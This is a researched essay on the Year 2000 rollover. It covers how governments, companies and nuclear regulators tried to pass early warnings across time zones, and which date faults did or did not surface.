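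One proposal aimed to pass on remedies as well as news. By September 1999 Australia and Japan had each found specialists in electricity generation who could talk people in other countries through a repair by telephone. When London reached midnight, the specialists in Australia would be 11 hours past their own and those in Japan 9 hours. The plan resembled what Tandem had done in 1992. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's later summary of its work mentions no call to these specialists.

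The person who could change a setting was usually the machine's operator or a supplier whose advice the operator trusted. Operators and suppliers didn't need permission from the centres in Washington, and many had not planned to wait for them.

### What companies arranged for themselves

John Good, an adviser to the Readiness Commission, told the Los Angeles Times that most of the foreign links to New Zealand connected an industry abroad with the same industry in New Zealand. American telephone companies had a counterpart group there, and American electric utilities were in touch with the unit that monitored New Zealand's electric utilities. California's state government had a programme called "Follow the Sun", which relied on tests and evaluations that the Silicon Valley companies Cisco Systems and Hitachi Data Systems carried out in New Zealand.

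Oil companies planned to watch the small refinery at Marsden Point, near the northern end of New Zealand's North Island. *The bug watch starts here* (Marks, 1999) describes it as the closest refinery in the world to the date line. If its computers crashed, engineers at similar refineries would have most of a day to find out why. Hospitals abroad were watching New Zealand's hospitals in the same way, according to the general manager of National Women's Hospital in Auckland.

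A supplier's technician beside a machine in Auckland, like those Japanese manufacturers sent, could report the model and software version along with the failure, and could ring someone who knew where else the company had sold that model. This took several fewer steps than the official route and provided details that a green, yellow or red rating left out. However, the company had no obligation to share what it learned with a competitor that used the same equipment.

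Banks got less early warning from New Zealand than other industries did, because bank branches there were closed until 5 January. Bankers could watch cash machines and card payments on the night, but not a normal day's business. They also worried that bad news might start a run on banks elsewhere, particularly in the United States. Large banks and exchanges could also get warning from their own tests. New Year's Day fell on a Saturday, so they could spend the weekend testing their systems and connections after the date changed, before customers returned on Monday. This gave New York more than two days between the rollover and the opening of the stock exchange, about three times as long as its lead time from New Zealand.

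Telephone companies shared more information than most. *Y2K Bug Doesn't Infect NS/EP Telecommunications* (Barrett, 2000) describes a database at the American government's coordinating centre for telecommunications (NS/EP stands for national security and emergency preparedness). The centre first intended the database only for American companies, then added 19 Canadian companies and 70 members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, so that everyone would have early warning. Companies could report anonymously, which was sensible because other operators needed to know which switch had failed but not whose it was.

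More than 90 command centres around the world sent reports to the database, and nearly 260 of those reports came over New Year's Eve and New Year's Day. The American centre also held daily conference calls and had private lines to the large companies' operations rooms. Its manager, Bernie Farrell, felt fairly confident about the telephone networks, which the companies had tested together. He was less sure about the electricity they depended on, because he had no detailed information about how ready the power companies were.

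### Midnight in New Zealand, Australia and Asia

At five past midnight in New Zealand, which was 6:05 a.m. in Washington, John Norton of the Ministry for Emergency Management said from the Beehive that utilities and the national power grid appeared to be holding up. The New Zealand Herald called the next two hours critical. The Readiness Commission held briefings at 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. Computerworld New Zealand (2000) reported that at the second briefing Logan announced that all 12 sectors the commission was monitoring still had no Y2K-related interruptions. He said the links to those sectors were also working, so broken communications did not explain the lack of reported interruptions. The regional centre in Wellington had received only reports of no incident that evening.

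Scoop's *Survey shows smooth start to the new millennium* (2000) reported that Statistics New Zealand surveyed nearly 100 large businesses due to open on 1 January, and none had a Y2K problem that kept it from operating normally. A few had minor incidents, which they fixed quickly.

Chris Goodyear, who managed Y2K work for a group of 11 hospitals around Christchurch, New Zealand, described the night as "almost anticlimactic" in Computerworld Australia (2000). But he would not feel "completely out of the woods" until the working week began, because much of the hospitals' medical equipment would not be in use before then.

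The Commission's 2 a.m. briefing coincided with midnight in Sydney, so Australians had heard only one summary from New Zealand, an hour earlier, when their own clocks changed. They had decided on their most disruptive precautions days before, so those decisions could not depend on New Zealand's experience. Sydney's underground stations were to close for 90 minutes from 11:45 p.m. in case the power failed, and the airlines Qantas and Ansett had cancelled domestic flights around midnight. The Australian government was also preparing to give other countries early warning. Its status website received a quarter of a million hits in its first five days, 60% of them from overseas and 10% from Virginia, across the river from Washington. A team of British civil servants travelled to Australia, 11 hours ahead of London, for the weekend.

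An hour after Sydney, midnight reached Guam, the first American territory to enter 2000. Koskinen announced that its basic services were working, that a plane had landed and that a baby had been born. Guam would have to issue food stamps by hand, but officials already knew they had not finished replacing the computer system. At DFS, a chain of duty-free shops and Guam's largest private employer, the tills kept working. Ron Schnabel, who ran the company's information systems in the Pacific, planned to stay until after sunrise to check its stock records and data warehouse. He cared most about the tills, because he could take his time fixing problems in the other systems.

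By late morning in Washington, about a third of the world had passed midnight, including Japan. Koskinen gave his first conclusion for Asia and the Pacific as a whole, saying there were "basically no significant problems in national infrastructure systems". He cautioned that the indications were preliminary and that services in some countries might suffer "gradual degradation" over the following days instead of stopping at midnight. White House officials said they would watch China and Russia especially closely. Eastern Russia had already crossed midnight, and the nuclear power station at Bilibino in Siberia was running normally. Nuclear regulators had their own alert system.

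The quiet continued into the afternoon. China, Indonesia and India all stayed green on the display, which surprised officials in Washington. One official, quoted in *Bug Watchers Scan Globe*, described it as "just a sea of green". Koskinen appeared every few hours with the same message. Indonesia had planned to wait for news of faults from New Zealand, but there was almost none.

American utilities had two reasons to be cautious about good reports from countries that reached midnight earlier. Koskinen said in January 2000, in an interview in the same newsletter as Barrett's article, that power and telephone systems in most developing countries had little digital equipment. Many relied on gauges and analogue controls that did not use dates. The Senate Special Committee also found that most fixes outside the United States had been temporary clock rollbacks. A computer with its clock set back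 to an earlier year did not reach 2000 that night. Its owner could truthfully report green, but that did not show how the same system with an unaltered clock would behave further west.

### Europe and the first American faults

Moscow reached midnight at 4 p.m. Washington time, Paris at 6 and London at 7. Forecasts for Russia had been gloomy, and some observers feared disruption to its natural gas exports. Finland's gas company, which bought all its gas from Russia, had publicly dismissed those fears beforehand, and it proved right. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that people close to a possible problem usually understood it better than distant forecasters. European governments also reported little after midnight, but reliable news services found incidents in Britain, Germany and Norway, which had reported none to the Global Status Watch.

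London's midnight was also midnight GMT, and several American systems that ran on GMT failed then, while it was still early evening on the east coast. Willemssen lists three:

- Soon after the rollover, the Defense Department could no longer process information from one of its intelligence satellites. The fault was in a computer at the ground station. Staff changed to backup procedures that covered the most urgent work, and the system was fully back on 3 January.
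- A system that warns airports of dangerous changes in the wind near the ground stopped at eight airports, from LaGuardia in New York to Denver. Technicians restarted it, which took between 5 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes.
- Ten minutes after the rollover, a weather display system began sending data with the year 2010. It rejected information from the National Weather Service and stopped updating properly for 13 of the stations that serve pilots. The contractor reloaded the software within 10 minutes, and everything was normal again after about two hours.

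None of the three faults caused an accident, and the Federal Aviation Administration said that neither of the aviation faults affected safety or service. Willemssen was more concerned about the wind alerts, because the agency had no backup for them and the fault could have mattered in severe weather. All three faults depended on GMT, so the earlier good reports from farther east had given no warning of them.

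If the wind-alert systems had used local time, those in New York, Atlanta, Tampa and Orlando would have stopped an hour before those in Chicago, St Louis and New Orleans and two hours before the one in Denver. The quickest restart took five minutes, so Denver's technicians could have been standing by with a known fix. Because the systems used GMT, all eight airports had to work out the fix at the same time.

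### Midnight in the Americas

When midnight reached New York, emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty and in direct contact with FEMA. According to the Senate Special Committee, this had never happened before for a single expected hazard. FEMA had about 800 people at work. Agencies began checking buildings soon after the rollover and found some faulty systems, such as door entry controls. Staff repaired these or made other arrangements.

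Much of the work at the Information Coordination Center was checking whether alarming stories were true. One website claimed that a system for dispensing drugs in hospitals had failed. The health department's representative asked the Food and Drug Administration, which investigated and found the story false. The check was useful because a hospital that believed the story might have switched off working equipment.

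Koskinen said on 3 January that some private companies were probably having computer glitches and not reporting them. By then the centre knew a good deal about whether services were running, but less about how many faults people had repaired without telling anyone.

### Whether any report changed a decision

There seems to be no documented case of a report from the east leading somebody further west to change a setting or repair a fault before their own midnight. Willemssen reviewed the faults that Americans and foreign governments had reported, including those that staff fixed within hours. In his examples, people found faults in their own systems, and no operator acted on news from an earlier time zone.

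The telephone companies came closest. The American coordinating centre shared three Y2K trouble reports with other companies, two of them about incidents overseas. Barrett says that regional companies dealt with those two, but he doesn't say what had failed or whether any company that received the reports checked its own equipment. Checking equipment, or changing a setting after a call from a company's Auckland office, would have been an ordinary and sensible response that nobody had much reason to write down. The lack of a record is therefore only moderate evidence that neither happened.

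The low number of problems reported from earlier time zones affected at least one decision. The coordinating centre had planned to keep a full staff round the clock, but it had begun sending people home by the time midnight reached Los Angeles. This was reasonable, provided that the centre could call staff back. It kept a few people on watch because the first business day was still to come.

From the start, one aim of the monitoring was to reassure the public. John Good told Gifford that New Zealand put resources into monitoring the rollover both because control systems might fail and because the public might panic. The International Y2K Cooperation Center counted public confidence among the achievements of the Global Status Watch. The network could fully meet this aim on a quiet night, but its ability to give early warning went untested. Almost nothing failed in the east, so nobody had to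 identify a faulty machine in New Zealand, find identical machines in Europe and get instructions to their operators before midnight there.

Information from elsewhere had changed repairs before 31 December, but over months instead of hours. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers initially feared would stop if their chips depended on the date. After about a year of testing, they found that lifts did not have the problem, so countries that started late could leave them alone. In mid-1999 the American chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing the systems at risk in chemical plants and how to fix them. A plant manager in another country could use it to check which of those systems the plant had, and still have several months to repair them.

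## The alert system for nuclear power plants

On the night itself, nuclear regulators tried to exchange within hours the kind of information that the chemical industry had put in its brochure. This suited the nuclear industry because many of the world's power stations use the same few reactor designs. Speaking for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Miraglia (1999) told Congress in *Y2K and Nuclear Power* that plant operators had found it helpful to share Y2K information through owners' groups, in which companies with similar reactors cooperate.

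### Why reactors needed news from abroad

By October 1999 all 103 operating American plants had reported that no remaining date fault could affect their safety systems. Most of the systems that protect a reactor were analogue, so the date could not affect them. Most of the faults operators had found were in computers for security and plant monitoring.

The NRC was less sure of the electricity grid, over which it had no authority. A reactor's fuel needs cooling even after the reactor shuts down, and the pumps normally run on power from outside. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over. If they fail too, the plant has a station blackout, which NRC studies had found to be a major contributor to accidents that damage the core. *Y2K Computing Challenge* (Willemssen and Rhodes, 1999), an audit for Congress of the industry's preparations, called the loss of outside power probably the most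 serious external risk.

Operators could have avoided some of this by shutting down for the night, as eight of the ten American nuclear fuel factories planned to do. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center advised power stations against it, because a shutdown has risks and running plants help keep the grid stable. Reactors would therefore be running at midnight, so their operators had reason to want news about computers and grids further east.

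The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is part of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The NEA's 27 members had 85% of the world's nuclear capacity. In *The millenium bug and the nuclear industry* (1998), the agency announced its first plan, a network of national coordinators who would exchange information by email. In February 1999, regulators and operators from some 20 countries met in Ottawa and concluded that national and international contingency plans needed more work.

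In May 1999, Travers proposed in *Agency Contingency Plans for the Year 2000 Computer Problem* that NRC staff watch foreign reactors on 31 December and use the time difference to inform American plants that had not yet reached midnight. The NRC then worked with the NEA and the International Atomic Energy Agency to develop an internet system for this, the Y2K Early Warning System (YEWS).

The Americans knew little about the plants they would be watching. Willemssen and Rhodes found little current data on the readiness of the 331 nuclear plants outside the United States. At the Ottawa meeting, participants from Canada, France, Japan, Spain and Sweden had said that most of their plants would be ready by July. Russian officials were still studying the problem. An American intelligence officer had since testified that Russia and Ukraine had started late, lacked money and were particularly vulnerable.

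YEWS could show whether a foreign plant had failed, but a night without failures meant little to an American operator who did not know what equipment the plant had.

### What a report contained and who could read it

A YEWS report covered how a nuclear plant was operating, whether the local grid was stable and whether telecommunications worked. Countries could also report that the date change had caused no trouble, so that others did not have to interpret a blank entry. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1999), the threshold for reporting a problem was lower than in existing emergency systems, which were meant for serious events. A faulty monitoring computer could be reported even if no radiation escaped.

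Participation was free and voluntary. For security reasons, only people who formally requested access and had a genuine reason to take part could join. American operators had read-only access, which let them follow foreign plants similar in design to their own.

If a monitoring computer had stopped at midnight in Japan, the Japanese regulator would have entered the fault in the system. Regulators in Paris and London could have read the entry almost at once, with up to eight or nine hours left before their own midnight. In the United States, where New York had 14 hours, a small team of NRC specialists would have judged whether the fault had safety implications for American plants and passed on anything important. An American engineer could also have found the entry directly but, because engineers had read-only access, would have had to ask any questions by telephone or through the NRC.

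The specialists were to start at noon in Washington, when it would already be 2 a.m. in Japan and South Korea. A larger response team would join them at 10 p.m., with inspectors at every plant and satellite telephones in case the ordinary ones failed. The team would pass on warnings, and it could also let a plant keep running if a date fault put it in breach of its licence but did not make it unsafe.

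Travers also assigned the specialists to stand by in case chips inside American plants failed because their clocks followed an earlier time zone. These chips could fail in the afternoon or early evening, well before anyone in America expected trouble.

### The October test

The NRC tested the system on 15 October 1999 as part of a full-scale exercise. From 6 a.m. a team in the United States read sample reports from foreign regulators. The NRC (1999) named 12 countries that sent reports, and the NEA's count of 13 presumably includes the United States. Only three of the 12, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were east of Europe, so they would have to supply most of the early warning for everyone else.

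The second part of the exercise simulated domestic emergencies. Staff from eleven American plants and three fuel facilities gave the NRC problems to handle, including a simulated communications failure that forced it to move all its headquarters work to Texas. Both agencies said the test had shown they could retrieve information about foreign plants. Neither described rehearsing the harder step, in which an engineer reads about a fault abroad, finds the same component in a domestic plant and acts on it.

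By 2 November, 25 countries had nominated more than 200 contacts. Eight of these countries, including Ireland and Norway, had no working nuclear power station and presumably wanted news of other countries' plants. Russia and Ukraine, with 45 plants between them, were not among the 25. In December, Howard, writing for the New Zealand news site Scoop, reported that 33 of the 34 countries with nuclear power had joined. He did not name the exception, but at least one of Russia and Ukraine must have joined after 2 November.

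Even a short-notice warning could have been useful to plant operators. The US Department of Energy explained that if the main monitoring computer at one of their plants failed, they could keep the reactor running for four to eight hours while they tried to restore it. Ukraine was one hour behind Moscow, so if the same computer failed at midnight in both places, Ukrainian staff would have had five to nine hours after the Russian failure before they had to shut down the reactor.

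### The faults at Japanese plants

Japan had 53 nuclear plants, more than any other country in Asia, and several had trouble on 1 January. The first accounts appeared while engineers were still looking for causes, so the table separates early observations from later findings.

| Plant | What people noticed | Time in Japan | Time in New York | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | Alarm when monitoring data failed to arrive | 12:02 a.m. | 10:02 a.m., 31 December | The clock in a sea-temperature sensor had jumped to 2099 |
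| Shika | Radiation readings stopped reaching local government | Shortly after midnight | Shortly after 10 a.m., 31 December | A clock had jumped to 2099 |
| Fukushima No. 2 | Display of control-rod positions failed | 8:58 a.m. | 6:58 p.m., 31 December | Clocks had jumped to 2036 |

The times come from Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* (2000), and the later findings come from StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000). *Electronic Weapons* also lists three failed record-keeping programs, two at Fukushima and one at Kashiwazaki. These bring the total to six confirmed date faults, none of which affected safety.

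Another plant, Takahama, stopped sending radiation readings to the Kyoto prefectural office for about five hours, according to Deseret News' *Japan Y2K rollover marred by N-plant glitches*. Takahama is not among the six, so its failure may have been unrelated to the date. Such coincidences were common that week. Web Japan reports that the government counted 47 incidents in five key parts of the private sector before 5 January and attributed 27 of them to Y2K.

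The Fukushima fault was potentially the most serious. Control rods slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, and operators need to know how far into the core each one reaches. When the display of these positions failed, operators got them from another computer while engineers checked the power supply and the processor. At 11:15 a.m. the engineers found that a clock on the board that controlled the display was set to 6 February 2036. They corrected it, and the display was working again at 2:12 p.m., a little over five hours after it had failed.

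That date may be a clue to the cause, which the company was still investigating. A 32-bit counter of seconds that starts at the beginning of 1900 returns to zero after 2^32 seconds, at 6:28 a.m. on 7 February 2036. If a program took 00 to mean 1900 and subtracted nine hours to convert Japanese time to GMT, its count would fall below zero and wrap around to 9:28 p.m. on 6 February 2036.

The time of the failure also suggests that the board's clock kept GMT, since 8:58 a.m. in Japan was two minutes before midnight in London. A GMT clock running two minutes fast would have failed then. If that was the cause, an identical board in Europe or America would have failed at about the same moment, and Japan could not have warned anyone. Travers had this sort of fault in mind when he mentioned chips set to an earlier time zone.

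### Whether the faults reached other plants in time

Published accounts do not seem to record whether anyone entered the Japanese faults in YEWS, or how quickly. The Onagawa alarm and the Shika failure look like the kind of minor trouble the low threshold was meant to catch. Computerworld's *U.S. Officials Cautious, Upbeat on Y2K Prospects* (2000) shows that American officials knew by late evening on 31 December about an equipment malfunction at a Japanese nuclear plant. They could have learned of it from YEWS, an embassy or the Japanese news.

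The public notices show roughly how quickly information was released. Japan's prime minister spoke about 50 minutes after midnight and reported no major problems. About five hours later, with two hours left before midnight in Paris, the government seems to have acknowledged trouble with monitoring systems at nuclear plants. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' notice about the fault at Shika, *Status of the Ishikawa Prefecture Monitoring System* (2000), is marked 11:01 a.m. By then it was after 2 a.m. in London and 9 p.m. in New York, and officials still had not confirmed that the date had caused the fault. Regulators may well have told each other sooner, since YEWS was meant to work in near real time.

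There is also no record of a western plant checking its equipment because of these faults. Even a prompt report might not have given an engineer much to check. The first accounts of Onagawa described missing data that arrived ten minutes later, which sounds like a temporary fault in a communications link. An engineer who relied on those accounts would have inspected the link and ignored the clock in the temperature sensor.

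The Fukushima report could have been more precise. Engineers there had identified the clock as the cause by 9:15 p.m. New York time, which left plants on the American east coast two hours and 45 minutes before midnight and those on the Pacific coast three hours more. An operator with the same board could have used that time to check its clock and, if the board kept local time, to prepare for midnight. If the board kept GMT, the check would have come too late to prevent a failure but could have shortened the search for the cause.

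### Plant reports and country ratings

The 60 American plants in the east reported to the NRC first, and all 103 in the country had reported by 3:15 a.m. in Washington, 15 minutes after midnight on the Pacific coast. The NRC's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) said that the last five had no operational problems.

Three reactors, at Limerick, Catawba and Vogtle, shut down in the 36 hours before the eastern plants finished the rollover. The NRC did not believe that the date was responsible. The Limerick reactor stopped almost 23 hours before midnight, after its main transformer failed. If the transformer had failed at midnight, the operators would have found it much harder to rule out Y2K.

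Some plants still had date faults. Less than 12 hours after midnight reached the American mainland, UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported minor date problems at five plants. The Los Angeles Times (2000) soon put the number at seven, with all the problems in systems that did not affect operations or safety. According to NS Energy, the European Atomic Forum, an industry body, later counted 16 computer faults at nuclear plants worldwide: seven in the United States, five in Japan (one fewer than StrategyPage's total) and two each in Spain and Britain. It listed none in Russia or Ukraine, despite the forecasts.

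Two British nuclear plants had faults in support software. Yet according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, Britain was one of 32 countries that reported no incidents to the Global Status Watch. Britain's green rating could be correct, but an engineer in Spain or America could learn nothing from it about the software. By contrast, a plant report under the YEWS rules could include such a fault and named the plant, so readers could look up its design.

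On this evidence, reports by plant were more useful than a country's green light, but less useful than the industry's standard reactor designs might lead one to expect. The faults that occurred were in clocks, sensors, displays and record-keeping programs, and reactor design mattered little for them. Two plants with the same reactor may have bought these components from different suppliers. The operator of a coal-fired power station might have owned the same temperature sensor as Onagawa, but would have had no obvious right to use the alert system.

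## Year 2000 faults that the first hours did not reveal

When midnight reached London, New Zealand had been in the year 2000 for 13 hours and had reported almost no trouble. Faults still appeared in Britain and America that night, and more turned up over the following weeks. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem compiled a long list of them from government, company and news reports. The committee could not confirm every entry, and some probably had nothing to do with the date. For example, the list includes a police computer outage in New Zealand, presumably the one that turned out to be planned. But for several reasons, nobody could have ruled out many of the other faults just because New Zealand had a quiet night.

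### A satellite system that followed universal time

The most serious American military fault that night stopped the Defense Department from processing data from spy satellites. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) places the fault at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the satellites. The system failed at 7 p.m. in Washington, or midnight GMT. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 1 January, controllers never lost command of the satellites.

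Later briefings by the Department of Defense give this sequence, in Washington time:

- **7:00 p.m.** Staff notice the failure, and by 7:30 they are sure it is real.
- **About 9:30 p.m.** They report it to their superiors. Admiral Robert Willard, who does not yet know, is telling reporters that there have been no problems.
- **10:45 p.m.** John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, hears about it.
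- **11:45 p.m. at the latest.** Staff are processing the most important data with a manual backup procedure.
- **Evening of Sunday 2 January.** The normal system is working again.

Three hours seems the best estimate of how long the outage lasted. Hamre first said about two hours, then two to three. Route Fifty's *Defense* (2000) says the system was down from 7 p.m. to roughly 10 p.m., and Aviation Week's *Spying Blind* also reports a loss of about three hours. But Hamre later said only that the backup was running "by a quarter to midnight", so the gap could have been as long as four hours and 45 minutes.

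Some newspapers reported a much longer failure. *January 2000 Intelligence News* (2000), a list of press reports from the Federation of American Scientists, includes a Chicago Tribune story headed "Satellites On The Blink For Days". Kenneth Bacon, the department's spokesman, called the story wrong, but his figures partly explain it. Processing stopped for a few hours and stayed below normal for the rest of the weekend, with the backup starting at about 50% of normal capacity and reaching about 90% over the next two days. The department first gave Monday morning as the time of full recovery, which may be why Willemssen dated it to 3 January.

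Officials and their critics also disagreed about how much the failure mattered. Hamre said it had no operational significance, although some data was permanently lost. Sources told Inside Defense that the fault affected the ground stations for five satellites, and that the agency had never tried to handle more than one manually for long. Outsiders could not settle the question because the details were secret.

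The system failed at midnight GMT because one section of the repair to its date handling was incompatible with another. Programmers had tested each section separately, since testing them together would have meant stopping the system, which officials had decided not to do. The date triggered the failure, but Bacon blamed the repair. On New Year's Day Hamre had suspected a different weakness in the testing, because a rehearsal could not put the satellites where they would be at midnight. By the Department of Defense briefing on 4 January, he too blamed the separate tests. A full test had exposed a similar problem in the FAA's traffic program in 1997, while there was still time to correct it.

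As with the other GMT faults, New Zealand could not have given any warning. Using local time would not have helped much either, because the faulty repair was specific to this system and New Zealand had no copy of it.

### Faults that waited for a payment run

On New Year's Day Hamre also warned that some of the Pentagon's business systems would not start until Monday. The first hours of 2000 tested equipment that runs at night, such as power stations and telephone exchanges, but not payroll or monthly billing.

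The United States would meet some of these faults before New Zealand. American banks were due to serve customers on Monday 3 January, while New Zealand's bank branches stayed shut until Wednesday 5 January. If both opened at nine in the morning local time, New York's branches opened 30 hours before Auckland's. A fault that appeared only when a branch opened would therefore have shown up in New York first, and New Zealand could have used it as a warning.

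Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, had a fault that took longer to show. Doctors and hospitals treat a patient first and then send a dated claim to a contractor, which checks it and arranges payment. After the rollover, some sent claims dated 1900 or 2099, which contractors rejected. The Senate committee says one contractor received about 11,000 such claims. A doctor's computer may have had the wrong date from midnight, but the contractor could not know until the doctor had seen patients and sent in the claims. Separately, a bank's problem with electronic transfers delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day.

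Card payments could also look normal at first, because a shop gets each payment authorised while the customer waits but sends the day's sales to be settled together after closing time. Some American shops had not upgraded their CyberCash payment software. According to the committee, their customers could still pay, but some shops could not settle the day's sales and some charges went through twice.

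Computerworld's *Merchants without Y2K fix may double bill* reports that CyberCash posted information about the fault on its website in December 1998 and mailed postcards to registered users. Some shops apparently missed these notices, particularly those that bought the software through a reseller. CyberCash called the problem "limited", while ClickZ's *The Y2K Bug Was in the Channel* repeats an estimate of some 6,000 shops. Information about the fault had been available for a year, and the upgrade was free. Another 18 hours' notice would have helped only if it had reached the shops that the postcards missed.

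Some faults on the committee's list could stay hidden for weeks or longer:

| Fault | When it took effect | How people could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility bills in Knoxville, Tennessee, due in January 1900 or January 2099 | At a billing run | Customers read their bills |
| Telephone statements for about 8,500 customers in Champaign, Illinois, dated a century too early | When the company produced its January statements | Customers read their statements |
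| Indiana driving licences valid for a year too long | When the state issued a licence after the rollover | Somebody checked the expiry date, which could be years away |

Other risky dates were still to come. Hamre said that the Pentagon would watch its systems again at the end of February, because some programs might not treat 2000 as a leap year, and on 31 December 2000, the 366th day of the year. The 366th day of an earlier leap year had stopped the computers at Tiwai Point and Bell Bay.

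Forecasters had expected faults to appear over a long period. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *'Y2K ready'* (1999) reported a consultant's view that systems could fail for months before and after New Year's Day. A food company had already thrown out good food worth millions of dollars because its computer read the expiry year 00 and treated the food as 99 years old. On the first weekend of January, Salon relayed a BBC report that 55% of potential problems were likely to appear after January. The consultancy Gartner expected problems to peak in mid-2000 and some to appear as late as 2003. Bruce McConnell, the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, was calmer in International Information Programs' *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K* (2000). He expected small faults to keep appearing over the next few weeks, but at different times, so staff could deal with them during normal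 work.

The forecasts are difficult to check because the people counting faults stopped early. America's Information Coordination Center ended full operations on 7 January, apart from a planned return for the leap day, and the Senate committee disbanded on 29 February. A wave of serious failures in the middle of the year would have been hard to miss, so if the peak Gartner forecast did occur, it probably consisted of small faults. Even if 55% of faults did appear after January, they may have caused a smaller share of the harm.

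### Equipment that New Zealand did not have

New Zealand's rollover gave little warning of faults in systems that nobody there owned. In the United States, calls to the emergency number 911 go to local centres with their own computers. The system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down on 29 December during Y2K testing, and the committee also lists problems in Orange County, Florida. The police of the Navajo Nation, a Native American territory, lost seven of the eight servers they used to send out officers and worked by hand until 19 January. The system around Minneapolis had trouble for several hours on 30 January, but the committee attributes that to an upgrade and does not mention the date as a cause.

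According to the committee's list, mobile computers in New Zealand ambulances failed. This was a possible warning for emergency services elsewhere, but the list does not include the make or model, and an American dispatcher would have needed both to know whether the failure mattered in Florida.

Some British card terminals failed before New Zealand reached midnight. CBS News' *Y2K Credit Card Bug Hits UK* reports that terminals made by Racal Electronics and supplied by the bank HSBC began rejecting valid cards on Tuesday 28 December. The terminals checked dates four days ahead, which on the 28th meant 1 January. HSBC said that about 20,000 terminals were affected, while a British newspaper cited by the Los Angeles Times (1999) put the number at 200,000. Shops could get round the fault by pressing the clear button twice. Koskinen said that the United States had no similar system, so the British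 failure was of little use as a warning to American shops.

The fault at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge is harder to judge. A computer there that tracked nuclear material developed a date fault over the New Year weekend, and workers used another system instead. Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen* reports that officials would not describe the fault because the computer had a classified function. New Zealand had no weapons plant, and so no copy of the whole system, but part of it might have been an ordinary component used in many countries, as the temperature sensor at Onagawa could have been. Because officials kept the details secret, owners of any such component could not find out whether theirs had the same fault.

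Medical equipment was better suited to warnings, because hospitals in many countries buy the same machines. On Saturday 1 January, hospital staff in Scotland noticed that a Swedish company's kidney dialysis machine was not disinfecting itself properly, which could spread infection between patients. McConnell's organisation sent a useful warning to its contacts around the world the next day. But by 4 January, British officials thought the date change had probably not caused the fault, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2000).

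### Faults that nobody reported

Australia was one of the 32 countries that reported no incidents to the Global Status Watch, although reliable news services had found some there. It reached midnight only two hours after New Zealand, so it was an important source of news for countries further west. The Senate committee listed public transport ticketing failures in Tasmania and South Australia, and ticket equipment on Sydney's railways that recorded the wrong date. Trains could run despite either fault, and the website concentrated on problems that reduced a service, so Australia could leave these faults out without breaking the rules.

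Companies had little reason to volunteer more. Reporting a fault embarrasses a company and helps other owners of the same system, who may be competitors. The company gains nothing from reporting once its own staff have repaired the fault. Willemssen points out that the US government could not require private companies to report every incident. Governments could be embarrassed too. Senator Bennett, quoted by Deseret News, said the committee knew of problems abroad that people had later denied out of embarrassment.

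Published lists of Year 2000 faults probably include too large a share of faults that the public could see. For example, the clock on the US Naval Observatory's website briefly gave the year as 19100. A program produces this error if it counts years from 1900, which gives 100 for 2000, and then puts "19" in front. Anyone looking at the page could spot the mistake, while a wrong total in a company's accounts might be noticed only by its own staff.

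National reporting rules also affected how many faults were recorded. Japan's coordinator said on 4 January that institutions nationwide had to report every glitch that might be related to the date. McConnell replied that most other countries had perhaps asked only for serious ones. The committee's list has 24 entries for Japan and three for Germany, which had about two-thirds as many people. Differences in reporting rules may well explain more of that gap than differences in the countries' computers.

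Militaries had a stronger reason to keep failures secret. Hamre, quoted by CBS News (2000), said he would not have revealed the satellite failure until a backup was running, because adversaries could have taken advantage of it. The Pentagon normally did not discuss such failures, but made an exception because it had promised to be open about Y2K. Hamre thought Russia probably would not admit to a blank screen in its missile-warning system, for much the same reason.

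The clock rollbacks that were common outside the United States also kept faults out of the reports. Hamre gave 1972 as an example of a year to which owners set their clocks back. Both 1972 and 2000 began on a Saturday and had a leap day, so a computer set to 1972 would show the right weekday throughout 2000. At midnight it passed from 31 December 1971 to 1 January 1972 and never had to handle the year 00.

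The committee lists the clock on Iraq's oil export pipeline among those that had been turned back. Turning back a clock did not remove the defect. A computer set back from 2000 to 1972, and kept running without repair, would first reach the year 00 in January 2028.

### How far New Zealand's preparation distorted the picture

American utilities chose New Zealand and Australia as early-warning sites because their preparations resembled America's, so even immediate reports of every fault there could not have shown what would happen where people had done much less. Observers also could not tell from a quiet night alone whether a country had repaired its dangerous faults or never had any.

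In New Zealand's final survey, from March 2000, the Y2K Readiness Commission found that more than a quarter of businesses had discovered potential date faults, while 5% had problems after 1 January. Among businesses with more than 500 employees, 98% had found problems beforehand, and none had serious ones afterwards. The Commission estimated that businesses had spent about $1.2 billion on Y2K, presumably in New Zealand dollars, though they would have spent part of this on new software anyway.

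Almost none of the problems at these 5% of businesses were visible on the night, so the early reports missed most of what went wrong, even in a well-prepared country. Many of these businesses were probably small, or found their problems only when staff returned to work.

The survey also suggests that repairs had worked. If more than 25% of businesses found potential faults and 5% later had trouble, then at least 20% found a potential fault and had no trouble. Some of those faults might never have done any harm, and the survey can't show how many. Los Angeles County had examined thousands of its own systems. In the State Department's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen cites the county's estimate that about 60% of what he calls its "intelligent systems" would have stopped without repairs. The county had an interest in justifying its spending, but it also knew its computers better than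 any outsider.

If repairs kept New Zealand's systems working, its success was good news for anyone who had made the same repairs. Suppliers sold corrected versions of the same programs in many countries, and programmers everywhere used a method called windowing, in which a program might read the years 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. When such programs got through midnight in Auckland, a bank in Italy that used the same method had some reason for confidence. But it still had to check the details, because programs that exchange records can read the same date differently. If one divides the centuries at 50 and another at 30, the first reads 40 as 2040 and the second as 1940.

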